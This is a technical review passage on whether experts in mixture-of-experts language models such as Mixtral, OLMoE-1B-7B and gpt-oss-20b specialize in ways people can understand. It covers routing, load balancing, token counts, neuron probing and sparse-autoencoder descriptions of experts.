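# Interpretability of mixture-of-experts models: whether experts specialize in ways people can understand

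## How a mixture-of-experts layer works and what it would mean for experts to specialize

A mixture-of-experts language model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, in which only part of the network runs on any given token (a word or a piece of one). In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and then a single feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this feed-forward network with several parallel ones, called experts, and adds a router, a small linear map that scores the experts for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run.

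Developers build models this way to reduce computation. Mixtral 8x7B, described in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them on each token. In a controlled comparison, *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) found that a mixture-of-experts model needed about a third as much training text to match a dense model that used the same amount of computation per token.

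The design might also make the model easier to interpret. If different tokens go to different networks, one network might handle chemistry and another French, and a person could see this division of labour in the router's choices. The word "expert" suggests this kind of specialization, but training rewards the model for predicting the next token and doesn't require each expert's share of the work to fit a category people would recognize.

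### From router scores to layer output

A token reaches the layer as a hidden state h, a vector of numbers (2,880 of them in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b). Because attention has already mixed in information from the preceding text, h represents the token in its context and not merely the token. The router is a matrix W with one row per expert, and multiplying gives one score per expert:

r = Wh

Each score is a dot product, so it is high when the hidden state points in roughly the same direction as that expert's row. The layer keeps the k highest scores and runs only those experts. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, turns the kept scores into positive routing weights gᵢ that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts produce:

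y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), summed over the k selected experts

The layer then adds y to h, and the result moves on to the next layer.

In an invented layer with four experts and k = 2, a token has the hidden state h = (1.00, −0.50) and router scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 3 have the highest scores, so they run and experts 2 and 4 do not. The softmax of 2.0 and 1.0 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 outputs (2, 0) and expert 3 outputs (0, 6), the weighted sum is (1.46, 1.61). Adding this to h gives the layer's output, (2.46, 1.11).

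In this example, expert 3 had a much smaller weight than expert 1 but moved the hidden state further. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that even when an expert is selected to process a token, its output may be close to zero. They therefore measure an expert's contribution by multiplying its routing weight by the length of its output vector, which gives 1.46 for expert 1 and 1.61 for expert 3 in this example.

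Models differ in when they apply the softmax. Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b apply it only to the selected scores, as above. OLMoE-1B-7B, built by Muennighoff and colleagues, applies it to all the scores before selecting. In the example, that would give weights of 0.61 and 0.22, which don't add up to 1. The same two experts run either way, since a softmax never changes the order of the scores, but anyone comparing routing weights between models has to know which method each one uses.

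Every mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and experts. Expert 5 in one layer has no special connection to expert 5 in the next, so anyone who refers to "the biology expert" has to specify the layer.

### Load balancing and shared experts

Unless training corrects for it, a router tends to send everything to a few experts. Those experts then get all the training and become still more useful, while the others never improve. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without any such correction, the first layer initially sent all tokens to a single expert. A second expert later received some of them, and the other experts stayed "dead weights" that took up memory. Imbalance also wastes hardware when experts are on different chips, because most of the chips have to wait for the busiest one.

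The usual remedy is an extra term in the training loss:

L = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the share of routing probability that expert i gets. With four experts and k = 1, perfectly even routing gives L = 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. Sending every token to one expert with full probability gives L = 4. Training pushes L down, which spreads the tokens more evenly across experts. Muennighoff and colleagues multiply L by 0.01 before adding it to the main loss.

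This matters for interpretability because the balancing rule can rule out some kinds of specialization. If the model computes L over a small batch that contains only a legal contract, the loss pushes the contract's tokens evenly across all the experts, and no law expert can form. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) describes early models such as OpenMoE as computing the loss on small batches like this, whose tokens often share a domain. When the same formula is applied to a large global batch, one expert can take most of the legal tokens as long as other experts take the recipes and the Python. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says the team chose the global version to encourage specialization. *Function Over Form* (2026) describes another method, which replaces the loss term with a bias for each expert and adjusts that bias according to how far the expert's load is from the average.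 This doesn't change the training gradient.

Shared experts are meant to reduce duplication. Nearly every token needs some common knowledge, such as grammar, and if every expert is optional, many of them have to learn it separately. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, run a few experts on every token, whatever the router's scores, so that these can learn the common knowledge and the routed experts can specialize. They also split each expert into several smaller ones and select more of them, because they worried that with only 8 or 16 experts, each would have to learn vastly different types of knowledge. Splitting 16 experts into 64 and selecting 8 instead of 2 raises the number of possible selections from 120 to more than 4.4 billion.

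Muennighoff and colleagues decided against shared experts after comparing a layer that selects 4 of 32 experts with one that always uses a single shared expert and selects 3 of the other 31. The layer with the shared expert did slightly worse. They point to the lost flexibility, since sharing reduces the number of possible selections from 35,960 to 4,495.

### The models that recur

Interpretability researchers need access to a model's router and weights, so most of their work uses a few openly released models. The figures for gpt-oss-20b come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and those for DeepSeek-V2-Lite come from the documentation of PaddleNLP, a software library for language models.

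| Model | Routed experts per layer | Shared experts | Selected per token (k) | Share of routed experts that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | none | 2 | 25% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | none | 8 | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | none | 4 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | none | 8 | 6.25% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 2 | 6 | 9.4% |

The last column is also the rate at which an average expert runs, so it is the baseline for any claim that an expert favours something. For example, an OLMoE expert that receives 12.5% of chemistry tokens shows no preference for chemistry. Models in use vary more widely than the table shows. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) covers ten models with 16 to 512 experts per layer, of which 2 to 10 run on each token.

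### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

In the common design, each expert is a network that first computes an intermediate vector a = Swish(Gh) ⊙ Uh from the hidden state h. G and U are learned matrices, Swish is a smooth function that suppresses negative values, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A third matrix then maps a back to the size of h. Each entry of a is a neuron. Dense feed-forward networks have neurons in the same sense, so the two architectures can be compared.

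Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, such as citations and Korean text. A neuron that responds to only one concept is monosemantic. Researchers also apply both terms to whole experts. An expert can be polysemantic even if every neuron in it is monosemantic, because different neurons in it can respond to unrelated concepts.

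The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. For example, a two-dimensional plane can represent three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active at a time, it is easy to tell which, but if all three are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together.

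A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this. It is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of a very large learned set, and then rebuilds the hidden state from those features:

z = Top-s(Ah + b), ĥ = Bz + c

The matrices A and B and the vectors b and c are learned, and Top-s sets all but the s largest entries to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between ĥ and h. For gpt-oss-20b, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used autoencoders with 131,072 features, of which 64 or 128 are active at once. A person or a language model then reads the passages where a feature is active and writes a label for it. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, but training doesn't guarantee this because it rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features.

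### Four answers to what experts specialize in

Jiang and colleagues looked for topic experts in Mixtral and saw no obvious pattern. In 2026 researchers still disagreed over whether single experts can be described. Herbst and colleagues argued that they can, while Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, argued that the sequence of experts is the better unit. Evidence can settle the question only if the candidate answers make different predictions. An opening bracket that appears in a mathematics paper, a computer program and a novel is a useful example for comparing them.

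If experts specialize by domain, the three brackets would go to three different experts, each along with the rest of its text. The mathematics expert would receive its bracket, the surrounding symbols and many of the ordinary words too. Dai and colleagues state this ideal when they define specialization as each expert acquiring "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". Under domain specialization, the distribution of tokens over experts should change sharply from one subject to another, and a single subject heading should describe what each expert receives.

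If experts specialize in particular tokens, all three brackets go to the same expert. *OpenMoE* (2024) calls this pattern "Context-independent Specialization". If it holds, we should be able to guess a token's expert from the token alone, and knowing the surrounding text should barely improve the guess.

Herbst and colleagues propose that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for scientific papers. Their prediction is mainly about an expert's output. A bracket-closing expert would process whatever token comes just before a bracket has to close, such as a letter, a number or a name, and would raise the probability of a closing bracket each time. Its effect on the model's next prediction would be narrow and consistent even if its input tokens seemed unrelated.

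Lasy and colleagues argue for superposed specialization, in which an expert serves a bundle of narrow, unrelated patterns. The expert that receives the program's bracket might also receive the names of herbs. Lasy and colleagues point out that text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so several categories must share each expert. They give two reasons to expect these categories to be unrelated. Unrelated categories seldom occur together and so interfere less, by the same logic as the arrows in the plane, and load balancing over small batches splits up related text. If experts specialize this way, an accurate description of an expert will need the word "or", probably several times, and the features that best predict its selection will fall into many unrelated groups.

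These answers can overlap. "Closes brackets in LaTeX" specifies both a task and a domain, and an expert that performed six such tasks would count as a bundle. The experts in a model also need not all fit the same answer.

### Selective, describable, fully described

A good deal of confusion comes from treating three questions as one.

Routing is selective if the tokens an expert receives differ systematically from the other tokens in the layer. Even a router with random weights meets this standard, because its scores are a fixed linear function of the hidden state h, so it sends similar hidden states to the same experts. Selective routing may also follow a direction in the hidden state that people have no word for.

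A person can describe which tokens an expert receives if someone who has read the description can predict those tokens in new text. Researchers usually grade the predictions with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted tokens that go to the expert) and recall (the share of the expert's tokens that the description predicts).

A description of an expert can be true without covering everything the expert does. Suppose an expert receives 1,000 tokens from a sample of text, including all 300 of the sample's closing brackets in LaTeX. The description "closes brackets in LaTeX" then has perfect precision, but its recall is only 0.3 and its F1 score 0.46, because it leaves the other 700 tokens unexplained. A researcher who looked only at LaTeX documents could easily miss those tokens.

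Lasy and colleagues raise this objection to several findings of apparent domain experts, including experts that run preferentially on one language. Such results show that an expert helps process Spanish, for example, but not that it does nothing else. Spanish may be a small fraction of its work over a broader range of text.

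## Counting which tokens each expert receives

The most direct test of specialization is to count. A researcher runs text with known labels, such as its source or language, through the model and records which experts each token selects in each layer. The basic statistic is the share of a label's tokens that go to a given expert:

share = (tokens with the label that go to the expert) / (all tokens with the label)

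Under uniform routing, each expert's share of tokens would be 25% in Mixtral and 12.5% in OLMoE-1B-7B. Since a share can't exceed 100%, an expert can receive at most four times the uniform share in Mixtral and eight times in OLMoE-1B-7B.

Uniform routing can be the wrong baseline. Suppose an expert in OLMoE-1B-7B receives 30% of all tokens, whatever the text is about. Compared with the 12.5% expected under uniform routing, it would seem to specialize in every subject. Dividing its share of legal tokens by its share of all tokens gives 1, which correctly indicates no preference for law.

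The result also depends on the layer, which tokens the researcher includes, and whether the count covers every selected expert or only the one with the highest score. Counting each layer separately misses patterns that may be more informative, those in the sequence of experts a token passes through.

### Three counts from 2024

Jiang and colleagues measured how Mixtral routes text from different sources in the Pile, a large text collection, at the model's first, middle and last layers (0, 15 and 31). In all three layers, the distribution of tokens over experts was nearly the same for arXiv papers, biology abstracts from PubMed and philosophy papers from PhilPapers. Only DM Mathematics, a synthetic dataset, had a slightly different distribution, mostly in the first and last layers.

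They did see some patterns related to syntax. In a few sample passages, indentation in Python code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. In layer 15, consecutive tokens of GitHub code had the same first-choice expert 28.1% of the time, against 12.5% for random assignment among eight experts. In layer 0 the figure was 14.9%, close to chance. The figure is probably higher in layer 15 because attention has by then mixed in context that neighbouring tokens share, while the hidden state in layer 0 mostly reflects the token itself. Uneven use of the experts would also cause some repetition. If one expert were the first choice for 30% of tokens and the other seven for 10% each, random assignment would produce repeats 16% of the time, still well short of 28.1%.

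*OpenMoE* covers a wider range of labels, on a model that selects two of 32 experts per token. The source of the text made little difference, though one expert was slightly more likely to receive code and another books. Programming language also made little difference, but natural language did matter. In a collection of TED talks in 12 languages, simplified and traditional Chinese both went disproportionately to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean to expert 14. Among types of task, mathematics stood out.

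The strongest pattern concerned individual tokens. The token "ed" went mostly to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led", which is the evidence for "Context-independent Specialization". Token preferences may also be a simpler explanation for the apparent domain preferences. Expert 21, which slightly preferred code, received many equals signs and line breaks, which are common in code and mathematics. A count by subject can't distinguish an expert for code from an expert for equals signs, so a researcher has to compare the same token across subjects.

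OLMoE-1B-7B's developers, by contrast, found that one expert in its first layer received nearly 100% of arXiv tokens, and that many others received well over or under 12.5% of the tokens from particular sources. The shares were much more even on C4, a general web crawl. When the developers ran the same count on Mixtral, every expert stayed close to 25% on every source, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' findings.

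The developers also measured vocabulary specialization, the share of a token's occurrences that go to a given expert. Here they counted only the highest-scoring expert for each occurrence. In layer 7, one expert received 98% of the occurrences of "Jesus" and 80% of "Holy". Another received 91% of "brother" and 78% of "daughter", and a third received every occurrence of "Sunday", "Tuesday" and "Thursday". The expert for family words was also one of the three busiest on books, so vocabulary may explain some of the domain preferences in this model too. These percentages don't measure what else each expert receives.

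We can also compute this statistic for the token the model is about to predict instead of the token it has just read. In later layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, routing followed the predicted token more closely than the token just read. Context-independent specialization can't fully describe those layers, because the prediction depends on the context.

In both OpenMoE and OLMoE-1B-7B, routing settled early in training. *OpenMoE* shows almost the same preferences at every checkpoint it compares, even after the developers sharply reduced the share of code in the training data. For OLMoE-1B-7B, the developers measured router saturation, the share of a token's selected experts that the router also selects for it at the end of training. This reached about 60% after 1% of training, compared with 12.5% for random routing, and about 80% after 40% of training. The first layer settled much more slowly. A model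 that has completed 1% of its training has probably learned few fine distinctions between subjects, so much of the division between experts may depend on simpler properties of the text.

### The Pile count on a newer model

In 2026, Lasy and colleagues repeated the Pile count on layers 4, 12 and 20 of gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. They divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by that source's share of the whole sample. This ratio equals the expert's share of the source's tokens divided by the expert's share of all tokens, so 1 again means no preference.

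This layer has 32 experts, and four run on each token. If the 16 sources were equally large and each had its own fixed set of four experts, 64 of the 512 expert-source pairs would have a value of 8 and the rest 0. Instead, the values clustered tightly around 1 in all three layers, although some experts had strong preferences for sources such as GitHub or arXiv. Lasy and colleagues consider the clustering consistent with their view that each expert handles a set of unrelated patterns. They accept that experts could still specialize in domains that cut across the Pile's sources.

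The contrast with OLMoE-1B-7B arises partly because its developers emphasized experts with extreme shares, while Lasy and colleagues looked at the distribution over all pairs. A model can have a few experts that do specialize in arXiv text even if the source of a text has little effect on most of its routing.

### Why the models differ

Mixtral may show so little specialization because it has only eight experts per layer. Each has to cover a wide range of text, so its preferences may average out. But OpenMoE, which has four times as many experts per layer, showed little more specialization by source.

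Another possibility is that Mixtral's experts started as copies of each other. Developers can build a mixture-of-experts model from a dense model by copying its feed-forward network into every expert, and the copies may remain similar. OLMoE's developers proposed this as the reason for Mixtral's even routing. *OpenMoE* uses it to explain why individual tokens are tied to particular experts in OpenMoE and DeepSeekMoE, which were both trained from scratch, but not in Mixtral. However, the claim that Mixtral was built from the dense model Mistral 7B is an inference. Jiang and colleagues say only that the two models share an architecture, and *OpenMoE* says only that Mixtral was "probably" built this way, citing a social media post. Training from scratch also isn't enough to produce domain experts, since OpenMoE has hardly any.

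Experiments better support the idea that load balancing over small batches can keep domain experts from forming. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that training software usually computes the balancing loss separately for each small batch, which may contain very few documents. In models with up to 42.8 billion parameters, the researchers found that balancing over the global batch improved both next-token prediction and performance on other tasks.

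Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a mathematical reason for the effect. They write each hidden state in a batch as

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is what all the tokens have in common and ξᵢ is what distinguishes token i. The router's scores are then Wμ + Wξᵢ. If Wμ raises the scores of some experts more than others, it does so for every token, and the load becomes uneven. For a simplified version of the loss, they show that a router close to the minimum must have a Wμ that adds about the same amount to every expert's score, which doesn't affect which experts win. In a batch that contains only a legal contract, μ would include whatever marks the text as legal. The loss would therefore push the router to ignore the very information it needs to form a law expert.

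Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, tested the effect of batch size by comparing 98 training configurations for a small model on Wikipedia text in eight languages, each with a different script. They measured specialization as the largest share of an expert's tokens that came from a single language, averaged over the experts. When they balanced over a single sequence, greater specialization left some experts underused. Balancing over as many as 64 sequences allowed a much better combination of specialization and even use, and the choice of balancing method mattered far less than the number of sequences. Models with 9.6 billion parameters also predicted text better when the balancing covered more sequences, with the largest gains on specialized text such as arXiv papers. It is unclear whether this explains the Mixtral result, since Jiang and colleagues don't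 describe how they balanced the model's experts.

In the same experiments, Falke and colleagues tested routing by domain with a reference router that reserved four of the 32 experts for each language. Applying this rule to every token gave the worst results, but the router beat every learned router they tried when they applied the rule only to the half of the tokens most clearly tied to one language and left the rest unrestricted. Digits, punctuation and names occur in all eight languages, so there is little reason to reserve them for one language's experts.

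This shows that some domain specialization can help a model, but the result may not carry over to subjects such as law and medicine. Languages with different scripts share few tokens, so a router could separate them by token alone. The experiment therefore can't distinguish domain specialization from token-level specialization.

### A "standing committee" of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a few experts receive most of the routing weight in every subject. They studied OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions that they sorted into nine domains. For each domain, they averaged each expert's routing weight, with the softmax taken over all experts. They then identified the experts that were among the top k in more than 80% of the domains and selected those with the best combination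 of high and stable rank, a group they call a "standing committee".

In the layers the paper highlights, committees of two to five experts received between 29.7% and 70.5% of the routing weight. The highest share went to four of the 64 routed experts in a layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Uniform routing would give those four a combined 6.25%. The exact figures may not be reliable, because one of the paper's tables lists average weights above 0.8 for several experts in the same layer. That is impossible if the weights add up to 1, as the paper's definition requires.

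A bigger problem is that, by default, they recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:", and at that point the model has to produce a letter whatever the subject. Similar routing across subjects would then be unsurprising and reveal little about how the model processes the question. The paper doesn't give its prompt template, so we can't tell whether the questions share an ending. When OLMoE's developers counted all the tokens in general web text, they found a much more even load across experts in one of the same models.

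Wang, Xu and colleagues also ran their analysis on web text in ten languages, where a shared ending is unlikely, but only for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They again found small committees, which received between 12% and 66% of the routing weight. This suggests that a shared ending isn't the only cause of the concentration. But most of the experts in these committees were different from those in the MMLU committees. The paper lists web-text committees for 14 layers, of which eight share one expert with the MMLU committee in the same layer and six share none. If the same few experts did the core work on all text, the committees should overlap much more.

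Wang, Xu and colleagues then disabled the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to at least 33%. The model depends on these experts, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with disabling random experts, or other experts that run equally often. Removing any expert with a large routing weight might do similar damage.

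### Routing follows the hidden state

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that all these counts reflect how similar the hidden states are, which may or may not match a category people would recognize. Because the router's scores are Wh, two tokens with similar hidden states must have similar scores:

‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. They derive a tighter version of this bound and confirm the pattern in five models. But tokens with very different hidden states can still go to the same experts in gpt-oss-20b, because its router reduces 2,880 numbers to 32 scores. Texts from different domains tend to have different hidden states, so a count can show domain preferences even if no expert is devoted to a domain.

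They also dispute that routing is independent of context. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to much the same experts in everyday text as in code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Their evidence consists of only one word and one six-token sentence, but it fits the finding that routing in later layers of OLMoE-1B-7B tracks the predicted token. They suspect that OpenMoE behaved differently because its developers didn't train it for long enough.

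In another experiment, they took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 different language models, and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use. To compare two sets, they divided the number of experts in both by the number in either. When two different models had solved the same problem, the overlap was about 60%, compared with about a third for two random halves of a layer's experts. Surprisingly, the overlap was roughly the same when one model had solved two different problems, so changing which model wrote the solution affected routing about as much as changing the problem. All the texts were mathematical, though, so the result doesn't rule out experts that handle mathematics in general.

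Routing on a prompt is also a poor predictor of routing on the reply. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave the model Ling-mini pairs of related prompts, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. Expert use was nearly identical while the model read the two prompts. Once it began to reply, the similarity sometimes stayed high and sometimes dropped sharply, and the prompts did not predict which would happen.

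In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, even a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon went to almost the same experts until the model began its reply. In each of the last two layers, the researchers kept only the 12 experts that ran most often on a single handwritten paragraph and removed the other 20. The model's loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but it rose substantially when the text included replies. The researchers' explanation for the similar routing is that gpt-oss-20b starts its replies with the same few formatting tokens, so its last layers prepare the same opening for very different prompts. Routing on unrelated prompts became less similar when they removed the chat format, as expected under this explanation.

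## Describing a single expert with neuron probes, learned features and written labels

Counts show which tokens an expert receives but not what it does with them. To find that out, researchers either examine the neurons inside the expert or try to describe the whole expert in words.

### Neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues tested whether neurons in experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. They used k-sparse probing, which measures how few neurons are enough to recognize a concept. (Here k is a number of neurons, not of selected experts.) To probe for subscripts in LaTeX, for example, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them in subscripts, and ranked the neurons by how differently they respond to the two halves:

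dⱼ = |mean of aⱼ on tokens with the concept − mean of aⱼ on the other tokens|

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j. They kept the k neurons with the largest dⱼ, trained a linear classifier on those alone and computed its F1 score on held-out tokens. If a classifier using one neuron scores about as well as one using 64, that neuron carries the concept by itself, while a much lower score means the concept is spread over many neurons.

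They ran this test on six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones, with 58 concepts such as adverbs, fractions in LaTeX and loops in code. Expert neurons did better in every category. The gap was largest at k = 1, where experts often had nearly perfect scores and dense models scored poorly. Models with sparser routing also scored higher. Mixtral, which runs 25% of its experts, did noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%, but still beat the dense models. Total size doesn't explain the difference, because OLMoE-1B-7B beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters on each token.

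However, the design favours experts. For each concept, the researchers reported only the best layer, and in mixture-of-experts models only the best expert in that layer. OLMoE-1B-7B has 1,024 experts, while OLMo-7B has 32 feed-forward networks. OLMoE-1B-7B also has about three times as many neurons, so one is more likely to match a concept by chance. The number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, since Mixtral has nearly as many as Qwen3-30B-A3B (3.7 million against 4.7 million). But the comparison covers only each model's best neurons, and typical ones could differ much less.

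A more serious problem is that they tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. Of 5,000 tokens, an average OLMoE expert receives 625, which leaves about 156 for the final test. The best of 1,024 scores on such small samples will owe something to luck. The filter can also upset the balance between tokens with and without the concept. A classifier that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of tokens that have the concept, so its score is

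F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

With p = 0.5 this is 0.67. If the router sends an expert mostly subscripts, so that p = 0.9, the classifier scores 0.95 without using any neuron. The paper doesn't mention rebalancing the tokens after the filter. A fairer test would score each expert neuron on all 5,000 tokens and count it as inactive whenever its expert doesn't run.

There is some theoretical reason to expect cleaner representations in experts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained tiny networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. The dense network had one 20-dimensional space, while the others divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts packed fewer features into each dimension, since a feature interferes only with others in the same expert. The dense network still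 reconstructed the features more accurately in every setting, but its lead shrank as the number of experts grew.

The toy model supports the neuron result only indirectly. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if it overlaps little with other features, even if it is spread over several neurons. Probing with k = 1 instead tests whether a single neuron is enough to detect a feature.

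Dense neurons may also be more useful than this comparison suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features for tracing a model's computations. That makes it harder to argue that neurons are useful for interpretation only inside experts. But dense and expert neurons could still differ in how interpretable they are, because a computation can involve few neurons even if each of them also responds to unrelated concepts. Testing this would require probing both kinds of neurons on the same tokens.

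Whatever advantage exists inside the experts may also disappear in the layer's output. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, trained small models on the same text and studied single coordinates of the vector that each layer adds to the hidden state. A language model described each coordinate from 20 passages where it was strongly active, and then rated how well the description fit 20 others. To penalize vague descriptions, the researchers computed

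specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

where r is the average rating and q is the rating that a description of some other coordinate gets on the same passages. The standard mixture-of-experts model scored 0.27 and the dense model 0.38. In both, randomly rotated axes did about as well as the model's own coordinates. This is unsurprising for the mixture-of-experts model, since all the selected experts add their outputs into the same coordinates.

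### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues reason that if an expert's neurons are fairly clean and its router sends it only certain tokens, a short label should describe the whole expert. To write the labels, they ran 2 million tokens of the Pile through each model in passages of 32 tokens. For each expert, they scored passages by the expert's largest contribution to any single token, measured as routing weight times the length of the expert's output vector, and kept the 40 highest-scoring passages.

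The researchers gave a language model 20 of these passages and the next tokens the expert promoted most, and the model wrote a one-sentence label. They found the tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies the expert's output by the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To grade the label, they had a language model judge whether it fit each of 20 new passages, 10 from the expert's own top 40 and 10 from other experts in the layer.

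The researchers labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B were often above 0.9. In the failures they examined, the label was usually too narrow. For example, one OLMoE expert completes many kinds of words and strings, such as "jungle" after "j". Its label mentioned only abbreviations because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.". The label had perfect precision but a recall of 0.3.

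Their clearest success is expert 17 in the last layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, which closes brackets in LaTeX and whose label scored a perfect 1.0. They sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and measured how far the expert's tokens differ from the layer's average, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The tokens the expert receives scored only 0.07, but the tokens it promotes scored 0.35. Similarly, an expert in layer 14 receives mostly common words such as "and" and "of" but promotes role-playing game terms such as "raid" and "spell". Counting input tokens alone would reveal little about what either expert specializes in.

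From examples like these, Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks and are neither domain specialists nor simple token processors. One exception, an expert in layer 9, receives fragments of names, many of them Asian or African, and is more specialized in what it receives (0.18) than in what it promotes (0.13).

Their statistical argument against domain experts is also weak. In late layers, output specialization is much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But finer categories tend to give higher scores for any expert, because merging categories can only hide differences. The 10 broad clusters also don't clearly correspond to subjects. The one they list as an example consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth".

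They also checked whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output. For 30 OLMoE experts, a language model used only the label to write sentences with a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, whose score it should raise. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers then ranked the layer's experts by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score.

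In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or in the top eight. Ranking first is good evidence for the label, but ranking in the top eight is much weaker evidence. Only eight experts run on each token and the rest contribute nothing, so any expert that raises the target's score at all is in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the labelled expert didn't run in 80% of cases. That figure alone doesn't support the labels, because an average OLMoE expert doesn't run on 87.5% of tokens. The contrast with the matching sentences, on which the expert ran consistently, does support them.

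### Many unrelated patterns per expert

Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study the router instead of the expert's output. Sparse autoencoders suit the router because it is linear, so it can use only information that a linear map can read from the hidden state. A simple classifier used the features active on a token to predict whether a given expert would run. Its F1 score was 0.73 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 in layer 11 of OLMoE-1B-7B. A predictor given only the token scored 0.30 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.56 on OLMoE. Token-level specialization explains a good deal of OLMoE's routing but much less of gpt-oss-20b's.

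To test whether each expert has one subject, researchers took the 20 features that best predicted the expert's selection and had a language model describe each one. They sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. An expert with a single subject should have features in only one cluster. The average was 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b.

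We can work out what chance would give. If 20 features fall at random into 50 equally large clusters, each feature misses a particular cluster with probability 49/50, and all 20 miss it with probability (49/50)²⁰ ≈ 0.67. The expected number of occupied clusters is therefore

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

Both models score about a third of the way from chance to a single cluster, so an expert's features are more closely related than a random selection but far from being about one subject.

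This is strong evidence against broad domain experts, though the prediction of exactly 1 is too strict. Lasy and colleagues list anatomy, diseases and medical procedures as parts of the medical domain, and these could easily fall into three clusters. The chance figure also assumes that the clusters are equal in size. It would be lower if they weren't, so the experts may be closer to random than they seem. Shuffling the features among the experts would give a better baseline.

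They attribute these mixtures to low interference between unrelated patterns and to load balancing. The first explanation assumes that an expert can apply different transformations to different kinds of input. The toy model can't test whether routers favour such mixtures, because its features were independent of each other.

The load-balancing explanation depends on small batches. OLMoE's full batches contain about 4 million tokens, which must cover a wide range of subjects. The explanation therefore applies to OLMoE only if its balancing loss was calculated over much smaller groups of tokens, as Qiu and colleagues say is usual.

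### RouterInterp

Lasy and colleagues used the features to write better descriptions, with a method they call RouterInterp. It begins with the routing margin, which is the expert's router score minus the score it has to beat to be among the top k:

mᵢ = rᵢ − τᵢ

Here τᵢ is the k-th highest score among the other experts, so expert i runs when the margin mᵢ is positive. For each feature, the method estimates how much the margin would fall without that feature. It then selects the 45 features that support the expert most on tokens where the expert runs, compared with tokens where it doesn't.

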